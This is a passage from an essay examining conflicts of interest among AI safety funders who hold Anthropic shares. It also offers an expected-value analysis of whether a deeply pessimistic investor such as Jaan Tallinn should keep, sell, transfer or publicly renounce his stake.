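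The statement accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Including both accusations allowed Soares, who wants AI development stopped, to sign the same text as Guillaume Verdon, who has campaigned under the name Beff Jezos to speed it up. A company could do both by asking for rules that sound strict but cost it little.

The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and Anthropic opposed the bill's first version. This is some evidence against the theory that safety groups work on Anthropic's behalf. METR's harsh October review of Anthropic's risk report is also hard to explain if METR is beholden to Anthropic.

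The refusal to fund PauseAI US fits the first charge, but there are other explanations. Coefficient Giving may think that protests don't work, or that they put off the officials it wants to persuade. PauseAI US also campaigns against every frontier laboratory, so denying it money would help OpenAI as much as Anthropic. Ideally, we would compare the refusal with how Open Philanthropy treated similar groups before Moskovitz bought his shares in 2021, but there was hardly any protest movement against AI then. Elmore also has an obvious reason to suspect the worst, having applied for funding and been refused.

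Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the capture charge by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also notes that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Tallinn's worries also predate DeepMind.

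So the investors didn't invent the alarm to protect their shares. Despite their early sincerity, they might still prefer remedies that Anthropic could accept, such as outside testing, to ones that would close it down. Tallinn shows little sign of this preference, since he supports some of the most expensive remedies proposed. Coefficient Giving, which spends far more and publishes only the grants it makes, is harder to judge. The first charge may well be partly true of its grantees, because a shortage of funders makes them cautious whatever the funder intends.

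### Moving the stake to a nonprofit

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred "their Anthropic stake" to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it, a spokesman told the New York Times. He wouldn't name the nonprofit. In November 2025, Coacci had described the transfer as "a $500 million stake in Anthropic", which leaves open whether they kept some shares.

The couple probably moved all of their stake. The newspaper's wording implies a complete transfer, and the spokesman's explanation would be misleading if they had kept a large holding. Stock worth $500 million in early 2025 would also be worth billions today, which matches the newspaper's description of the stake. But neither account gives the number of shares, so a complete transfer isn't proven.

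Bass may be right that the Good Ventures Foundation received the shares, but this is unconfirmed. The most recent tax return in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer. The next year's return should show the gift if the foundation received it. Bass's figure of $7.7 billion looks like an estimate, because it is close to $500 million multiplied by the rise in Anthropic's valuation between March 2025 and May 2026.

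If he is right, Anthropic makes up a large part of the foundation's wealth. It had $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024. If those assets kept their value and it then also held $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, about half of its money was in one company:

7.7 ÷ (7.7 + 7.9) ≈ 49%

In that case, a fall of 50% in Anthropic's share price would cut the endowment by about a quarter.

The transfer prevents Moskovitz from profiting personally from the shares if Anthropic does well, because US law doesn't let donors take back what they have given to a charity or spend it on themselves. But he and Tuna had already signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, promising to give away at least half of their wealth, so personal gain may never have been the main temptation.

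The donors' programmes still gain when the shares rise. Tuna and Moskovitz are two of the three directors of the Good Ventures Foundation, which has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. It relies on Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs. If the foundation holds the shares, the couple still decide how to use the profit, and a higher share price means more money for both malaria prevention and AI safety. Hoping for Anthropic's success for this reason is worthier than doing so out of greed, but it could bias a person's judgement just as much. Selling the shares and buying a broad index fund would remove most of this interest.

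Forbes still counts Tallinn's stake as part of his personal fortune. He is also more directly involved than Moskovitz in choosing grants, since he adds his own estimates at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By these measures his conflict of interest is larger than Moskovitz's, although he criticizes the industry more harshly.

### Conflict rules and a marriage

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates or recommends a grant to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might affect their work. The list must cover relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, and staff must update it at least once a year. For each conflict, the organisation's lawyers decide whether to have the staff member tell the grant's approvers, ask someone independent to review the grant, or remove the staff member from work on it. Staff may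 not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, or use confidential information to trade shares in any company.

The published policy is sensible, but it is written for employees. It requires grant officers to report gifts worth more than $50 from grantees and doesn't mention the donors' stake in Anthropic. Recusal wouldn't work well for the donors either. A grant officer can hand an application to a colleague, but Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of the budget, and the staff know what the two of them own. A better safeguard would be to give organisations that examine Anthropic several years of funding in advance, which nobody could withdraw after a critical report. In the example of the cautious director, that would bring the expected loss close to zero until the grant came up for renewal.

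Karnofsky's marriage was the most personal of these ties. He was a leader of Open Philanthropy when his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to found Anthropic in 2021. Under the current rules, a grant officer married to an Anthropic founder would have to report the marriage, and the lawyers could keep the officer away from grants that might affect the company. Recusal is much harder for a leader, who helps to choose the strategy and the staff. Nearly every large AI safety grant affects Anthropic in some way, so strict recusal would have kept Karnofsky out of one of the organisation's main programmes.

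He joined Anthropic in January 2025, reporting to Jared Kaplan and working on its responsible scaling policy. Anthropic didn't announce the hiring, and Mathews and Goldman reported it after he updated his LinkedIn profile. He later led the February 2026 revision of the policy, which dropped the promise to stop even if others didn't. After readers questioned his description of his interests, he edited one of his posts to state that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic, but he declined to give the amount.

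So readers know that the conflict exists, but not how large it is. Joining Anthropic made his position clearer, since nobody now expects him to be a neutral funder. But many of his former colleagues still work at the organisation he helped build, which funds much of the outside scrutiny of Anthropic.

### A field that lives on Anthropic shares

The donors who bought shares in 2021 may soon be a small part of this problem. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price. The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders haven't settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients, and they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how the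 founders vote their controlling share.

The company's staff are the second source. About half of them pledge shares to charity through a matching programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees give, and one for each share that newer employees give. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), so little of this money has reached anyone yet.

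At the closing price of 23 November, the fund, the staff pledges and the company's matching shares were worth about $144 billion, and the founders' pledges added roughly another $118 billion. Most of this money may go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health and animal welfare. But even one per cent of the total would be $2.6 billion, more than twice what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

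Coefficient Giving may also advise many of the new donors. Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. The Next Web warns that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Until now, the money for that scrutiny has come mainly from Facebook shares, whose value doesn't fall when someone finds a fault in Claude.

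If a campaign to slow Anthropic down led to a law that reduced the company's value by 30%, the pledges and the fund together would now lose about $79 billion. Someone who runs a malaria charity could reasonably worry about that loss even if they owned no shares. People in AI safety who think of themselves as altruists would feel the same pressure, and moving shares into a charity does nothing to relieve it.

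The money is also unreliable. The estimate for the fund, the staff pledges and the match fell by $12 billion between 19 and 23 November, only because the share price dropped. Charities that had relied on promised grants from FTX's Future Fund were badly hurt when it collapsed. Anthropic's donors earned their equity from a real business, so courts are unlikely to claw back their gifts as they did FTX's. But a charity that hires fifty people based on a revocable pledge could still have to dismiss them.

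Even donors who sold all their shares would often share a worldview with Anthropic's staff. Dario Amodei's involvement in effective altruism goes back to 2008, and he was friends with Karnofsky long before Anthropic was founded, according to the New York Times investigation that *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) draws on. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. People who have known each other that long may overlook the same mistakes, whether or not they have a financial interest.

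In an October 2025 post, Coefficient Giving conceded that it supplied "a concentrated share" of the field's money and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. New donors from Anthropic would help only if they chose their own grantees, and even then their money would come from the company that many of those grantees study. Anthropic's scaling policy says that its outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to those reviewers. Tarbell refuses gifts from the staff of frontier AI companies. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety, which both attacked Anthropic in November, had no published policy on such gifts as of March 2026.

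## Can someone who expects alignment to fail own a frontier laboratory?

Jaan Tallinn's warnings about AI have become more severe as his Anthropic shares have risen in value. Dina reports that in December 2026, about two weeks after the company went public, he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people failed to keep AI under control. He also wanted companies to stop training new models, which would end Anthropic's plans for growth. Whether owning the shares is consistent with these views depends on what the shares are meant to achieve and what he believed when he bought them.

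### How Tallinn's fears changed

When he met Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009, Tallinn mainly feared that recursive self-improvement might produce an AI that nobody could switch off. He told Manifold that the meeting convinced him he had to do something about it. He invested in DeepMind within the next few years.

By 2018 he was less sure how things would go wrong. He still thought a laboratory might lose control of a self-improving system by accident. But he also thought machine learning might produce systems that were at least as capable as people but didn't understand their own workings well enough to improve themselves quickly. Humans would then no longer be the best planners on the planet, and the world could become unstable even if no system suddenly escaped. He gave some weight to every argument in which he couldn't find a mistake, so new arguments made him more uncertain, though not necessarily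 more hopeful.

He also thought there was a significant chance that the human economy wouldn't survive the arrival of human-level AI. Money would then be useless, so he planned to give his away faster. Three years later he led Anthropic's first funding round. He hasn't published how likely he thought alignment was to succeed at the time, and his remarks from those years aren't deeply pessimistic.

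His remarks of April 2023 come much closer. He said that "Plan A failed", and he complained to Semafor of a "dissonance between privately being concerned" about AI and publicly avoiding any step that would deal with it. He still considered Anthropic the most careful laboratory, but he believed that even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI from getting out of control. He thought the best thing governments could do was to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, which would restrain Anthropic as much as its rivals.

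Three years later, he refused to give Manifold an overall probability of disaster because he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. But he said that if he stopped working on AI risk, the world would be "80% doomed or something". He expected the most dangerous systems within years rather than decades, but said he wasn't 90% sure of any of his claims about timing.

The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026) reports that in the BBC interview he asked governments to halt the training of new models temporarily. People could keep using existing models while governments and researchers developed stronger safeguards and studied the risks. So he seems to think that alignment might succeed if researchers had more time, and his pessimism is about the present course. That matters for the shares because Anthropic is one of the companies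 setting the present pace.

### Moskovitz's milder view

Dustin Moskovitz has said much less about what he expects. According to the New York Times report that Jacobine reproduces, he has been both intrigued and troubled by AI for years, and his Anthropic investment "is not making him happy" now that it has paid off. In it, he asks the frontier companies to slow down but doesn't call for a halt to training or give a probability of extinction.

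These views are easier to reconcile with Moskovitz's investment. Someone can think that a careful company improves the odds of a good outcome, buy shares in it, and later decide that the whole industry, including that company, is moving too fast. Moskovitz would be inconsistent only if he had thought in 2021 that Anthropic would speed up AI enough to outweigh its better safety work, and he says he invested to promote safety.

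### When a careful company is worth backing

The link between an investor's pessimism and the decision to invest can be written as a short formula. Call it success if people develop advanced AI without losing control of it, and define four quantities:

- *d* is how much the investment raises the chance that the careful company leads the field
- *c* is the chance of success if the careful company leads
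- *o* is the chance of success if another company leads
- *a* is the chance of success lost because the investment makes AI development faster

If the careful company would have led with probability *L* anyway, the chance of success without the investment is *L* × *c* + (1 − *L*) × *o*. The investment moves a probability *d* from the second term to the first, then costs *a*. Subtracting one total from the other leaves *d* × (*c* − *o*) − *a*, so the investment helps if

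*d* × (*c* − *o*) > *a*

The table uses invented numbers, with *d* at 0.05 and *a* at 0.005 throughout.

| Investor's beliefs | *c* | *o* | Gain, *d* × (*c* − *o*) | Net effect on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.01 | +0.005 |
| Pessimist who trusts the careful company | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | +0.005 |
| Thinks the odds are even and the companies much alike | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 |
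| Deep pessimist | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.001 | −0.004 |

The optimist should invest and the deep pessimist should not. The pessimist who trusts the careful company expects failure whoever leads, but gains exactly as much as the optimist from investing, because the gain depends on the gap between *c* and *o*. With these values of *d* and *a*, investing is worthwhile only if that gap is more than ten percentage points, which is impossible for anyone who gives even the careful company less than a 10% chance of success.

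Tallinn's "80% doomed" therefore doesn't settle whether he should have invested. Suppose the careful company has a one in three chance of leading, with *c* at 0.4 and *o* at 0.1. The overall chance of success is then only 20%, but the gap between *c* and *o* is 30 points. His 2023 remarks count more against investing, because if conscientious companies can't keep AI under control either, the gap has nearly closed.

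The formula may also explain why DeepMind once looked like a better bet. Demis Hassabis planned to build a lead and then stop to work on safety, so a DeepMind victory would have given researchers time that another company's victory would not. That made *c* much larger than *o*. Once several companies were close behind, a laboratory that stopped would only have dropped out of the race. Tallinn told Manifold that slowing down one company has the same effect today, which leaves a careful company with fewer ways to act on its caution.

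### Why a pessimist should care about lost time

The deep pessimist's row of the table has a weakness. It keeps *a* at 0.005, but someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless should also think that faster development does little harm to it. Suppose faster development removes 1% of whatever chance of success there was. The optimist then loses between 0.007 and 0.009, and the deep pessimist between 0.0003 and 0.0005. Both losses are smaller than the gains in the table, so both should invest.

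A pessimist can avoid this result by valuing time for some other reason. The obvious one is that governments need time to stop the race. Say that a halt would raise the chance of success to 50%, from about 3% on the present course, and that faster development makes a halt one percentage point less likely. The loss is

0.01 × (0.5 − 0.03) = 0.0047

and adding the 0.0003 of lost alignment research brings *a* back to 0.005. On these numbers, nearly all the harm of backing a careful company comes from making a halt less likely.

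This is close to how Tallinn now thinks. He told Manifold that the Future of Life Institute chose six months for its 2023 pause partly to show that no pause was feasible without government intervention. He thinks most governments outside the United States and China don't understand what is coming, but could have considerable bargaining power if they did. For someone who hopes to make them understand, losing a year matters even if alignment researchers would have made little progress in that time.

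Tallinn was less focused on a halt in 2021, so this doesn't show that he was inconsistent then. But it means his present beliefs would be a poor reason to make the same purchase again.

### Using access to bring about a halt

By the same arithmetic, a deep pessimist could have a reason to own shares. If being an investor made a halt one percentage point more likely, it would add 0.0047 to the chance of success. The total gain would be 0.0057, slightly more than the 0.005 loss. A shareholder who could persuade the head of a frontier laboratory to support a halt might do more good than harm, even if the laboratory's alignment work were almost worthless.

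There is some basis for this hope. Tallinn was encouraged that Dario Amodei and Hassabis both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026, and governments may listen more to a company that asks for restraint at its own expense. But it is hard to show that the shares help. The public record has no clear case of an investor changing one of Anthropic's decisions, and Amodei rejects a general pause. When Manifold's host asked Tallinn whether he had helped to delay the release of Claude Mythos, Tallinn said he hadn't directly. He said that each stakeholder has less say as Anthropic grows, and that its decisions now move too fast for someone who doesn't live nearby to follow. He doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

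Tallinn may not need shares to be heard. He said that he has fairly good relations with the people who run the leading AI companies, and he has known Hassabis since about 2011, before Google bought out DeepMind's shareholders in 2014. Sam Altman is a partial exception, since the two hadn't spoken for about two years. Tallinn never invested in OpenAI, so owning shares may help a little to maintain these relationships, but two cases are too few to show much.

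Someone who expects alignment to fail but keeps shares for access could test whether that access gives him influence. He could ask Anthropic for something specific, such as public support for an international halt, and decide in advance when he would sell if the company refused. Otherwise, he can use the hope of future influence to justify holding the shares indefinitely.

### Paying for a halt

A donor who thinks alignment research has little chance of succeeding in the time available can still pay for campaigns, diplomacy, and research into how countries could check one another's data centres. In April 2026, Tallinn guessed that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and probably less than $1 billion on safety research. The second figure now looks low, since Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year. Even if the world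 spends $2 billion a year on safety research, Tallinn's estimated $18 billion would match nine years of that spending.

Tallinn has changed how he tries to bring about a halt. He told Manifold that he began by supporting a few small groups and trying to interest academics. He later concentrated on legislators, which went badly under the current US administration. He is now trying to build public demand for rules, so that politicians have a reason to act. He mentioned human cloning as a technology that companies could have made profitable but people mostly chose not to develop, and the long effort to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons as a partial success. Neither closely resembles AI, which already earns its makers billions of dollars.

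Hedging can be a reason to own AI shares until the cause needs the money, but waiting makes less sense for a deeply pessimistic donor than for one who expects decades of safe progress. Suppose a donor thinks that each year brings a one in four chance that it becomes too late to stop AI. A dollar kept for three years then has only a 0.75³, or 42%, chance of still being useful. To make up for this, the shares would have to return about 33% a year. A donor who expects extinction within a few years has little reason to plan a large gift for 2035.

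A campaign for a halt would also reduce the value of the shares as it began to succeed. If investors expected a halt to cut Anthropic's share price in half and thought it had an even chance of happening, the price would fall by about a quarter before any halt, and $18 billion of stock would be worth $13.5 billion. A donor who expected the campaign to get that far would do better to sell early.

A pessimist could also spend the money badly. Tallinn warned that in AI it is much easier to be sure of having an effect than to know whether the effect is good. He said much of safety researchers' technical work has helped companies build more capable models. This is a reason to be careful about which research to fund, and it makes work aimed directly at a halt look better by comparison. But it doesn't justify keeping the money in Anthropic, where any effect on capability is surely larger.

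### Selling doesn't take money out of Anthropic

Tallinn can't undo his 2021 purchase by selling his shares, because another investor would pay him for them and Anthropic would have as much cash as before.

A sale can still affect the company by raising its cost of capital, the return investors require. If enough people refuse to own the company, the remaining investors have to hold more of it than they would like, which they will do only at a lower price. The company then has to issue more shares to raise the same sum, and projects that were barely worth funding may no longer be.

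Most research suggests that this effect is small unless a great many investors take part. In 2021 the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that when socially minded investors avoid certain companies, the cost of capital changes too little to have much influence on what those companies build. Other investors usually need only a small discount to buy the unwanted shares, particularly if those shares behave much like others in the market. Share prices also changed little when companies joined or left a well-known index of socially responsible firms. Berk and van Binsbergen advised socially minded investors to own the shares and use their votes instead.

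Some evidence suggests larger effects. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that American tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares had returned about 3% a year more than comparable ones, which suggests that widespread avoidance by investors had kept their prices low. Later researchers attributed most of the difference to ordinary features of the companies, such as high profits. Even if Hong and Kacperczyk were right, they were measuring the effect of large institutions avoiding those industries for decades, and there is no comparable boycott of AI.

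Tallinn holds a little over 1% of Anthropic. If his selling permanently lowered the share price by 1%, which is probably an overestimate, the company would have raised about $1.1 billion less from the $107 billion of new stock it sold in November. It could have made up the difference by issuing 1% more new shares. He would have up to $18 billion to spend on stopping the race. For a deep pessimist, what the seller does with the proceeds is likely to matter far more than the sale's effect on Anthropic.

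Buyers would also be easy to find. Dina reports that Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on that exchange, on 21 December. Funds that track the index will have to buy the stock regardless of the company's safety record. A sale would reverse Tallinn's original aim of displacing indifferent investors if his shares went to these funds, which take no position on AI.

### What a seller gives up

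Losing the votes would matter very little, because the founders hold a majority whoever owns the other shares. Berk and van Binsbergen's advice to stay and vote therefore helps little here.

A seller would also miss any further rise in the price, which matters more to someone who wants a large budget. He might lose some goodwill among the founders, especially if he said he was selling because they were endangering everyone.

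Owning a stake also draws attention to Tallinn's warnings. Dina and The Express Tribune both identified him by his connection to Anthropic in their headlines about the BBC interview. A warning from someone who stands to lose billions of dollars is more newsworthy than the same warning from a retired programmer, and harder to dismiss as coming from an outsider. But he would keep much of that authority if he sold his shares, because he would still be the person who led Anthropic's first funding round. Giving up the shares might also get more attention than anything he has said while owning them.

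Neither report gives Tallinn's reason for still owning the stock. The simplest explanation may be that he can't sell yet, since early investors in a newly listed company often have to wait several months. If so, we can't infer anything about his intentions from the fact that he hadn't sold by early December. His behavior in Anthropic's earlier years is slightly better evidence, because it was possible to sell then, as FTX's estate did to private buyers in 2024. But he may have sold some shares privately without announcing it.

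### Four choices for a deep pessimist today

An early investor who has become deeply pessimistic about alignment has roughly four choices in December 2026. The table assumes the investor is free to sell.

| Choice | Money for a halt | Access to Anthropic | Public message | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shares | None until a later sale or gift | Probably unchanged | Mixed, if the owner also calls for a halt | The money may come too late |
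| Sell and donate the proceeds | Available at once | Probably weaker | Modest, unless the donor explains the sale | No share in any later rise |
| Transfer the shares to a nonprofit | Depends on when the nonprofit sells, and what it may fund | Probably much the same | The donor no longer profits personally | Leaves the decision to sell for later |
| Sell and publicly renounce the company | None, unless the seller also donates | Weakest | Strongest | Hard to take back |

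Keeping the shares makes sense for a pessimist who has a realistic prospect of influencing the company, or who expects the price to rise faster than the time for action runs out. Both are possible, but someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years and admits that he can't make the company act has little reason to count on influence, and the price would have to rise at a rate that few shares sustain.

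Selling and donating fits deep pessimism better. Selling gradually can avoid pushing the price down, give charities time to hire, and let the seller change his mind about the remaining shares if circumstances change. Selling everything at once would be reasonable only if he could already name good uses for the money. Otherwise he might need to spend the first year building organisations that could use much larger grants.

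Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's transfer of their stake to a nonprofit stops them from profiting personally, but on its own it neither pays for anything nor reduces anyone's interest in Anthropic's success. If the nonprofit is a US private foundation, it generally has to pay out only about 5% of its assets a year, which is very slow for someone who expects disaster soon. It would also pay a heavy tax on money it spends lobbying for a law, and a halt would require laws. A social welfare organisation, another kind of American nonprofit, can lobby freely. Because the couple haven't named the nonprofit, outsiders can't tell how much of the stake could go to lobbying.

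There is some evidence that publicly renouncing shares has political effects, even though it barely changes their price. In a 2013 Oxford study, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury reviewed earlier divestment campaigns, including those over tobacco and South Africa. They found that the direct financial effects were limited, but that nearly every campaign was followed by laws restricting the companies concerned. They thought stigma threatened those companies more than the direct financial effects did, because it puts off customers, recruits and politicians. The campaigns may not have caused the laws, since public anger could have produced both. Still, a deep pessimist who thinks only governments can stop AI should care more about the possible political effect than about Anthropic's share price.

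One investor's renunciation isn't a campaign, and it could easily backfire. If Tallinn sold near the peak, denounced the company and kept $18 billion, many people would conclude that he had just taken his profit. Giving the money away would make his message more believable, just as people took Jacob Coxon more seriously because he resigned before his shares vested. A pessimist can therefore combine the options by selling over time, donating the proceeds to groups working for a halt, and saying plainly why.

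All of this is less pressing for a milder critic such as Moskovitz. If he thinks the frontier companies will probably manage alignment once they slow down, having a relatively careful one in the lead could still matter a good deal, so he could consistently keep a stake in Anthropic while asking it to go more slowly. Tallinn has more to explain, because he wants governments to stop the work that gives his shares most of their value. If he thinks he can help bring that about, he has good reason to sell first.
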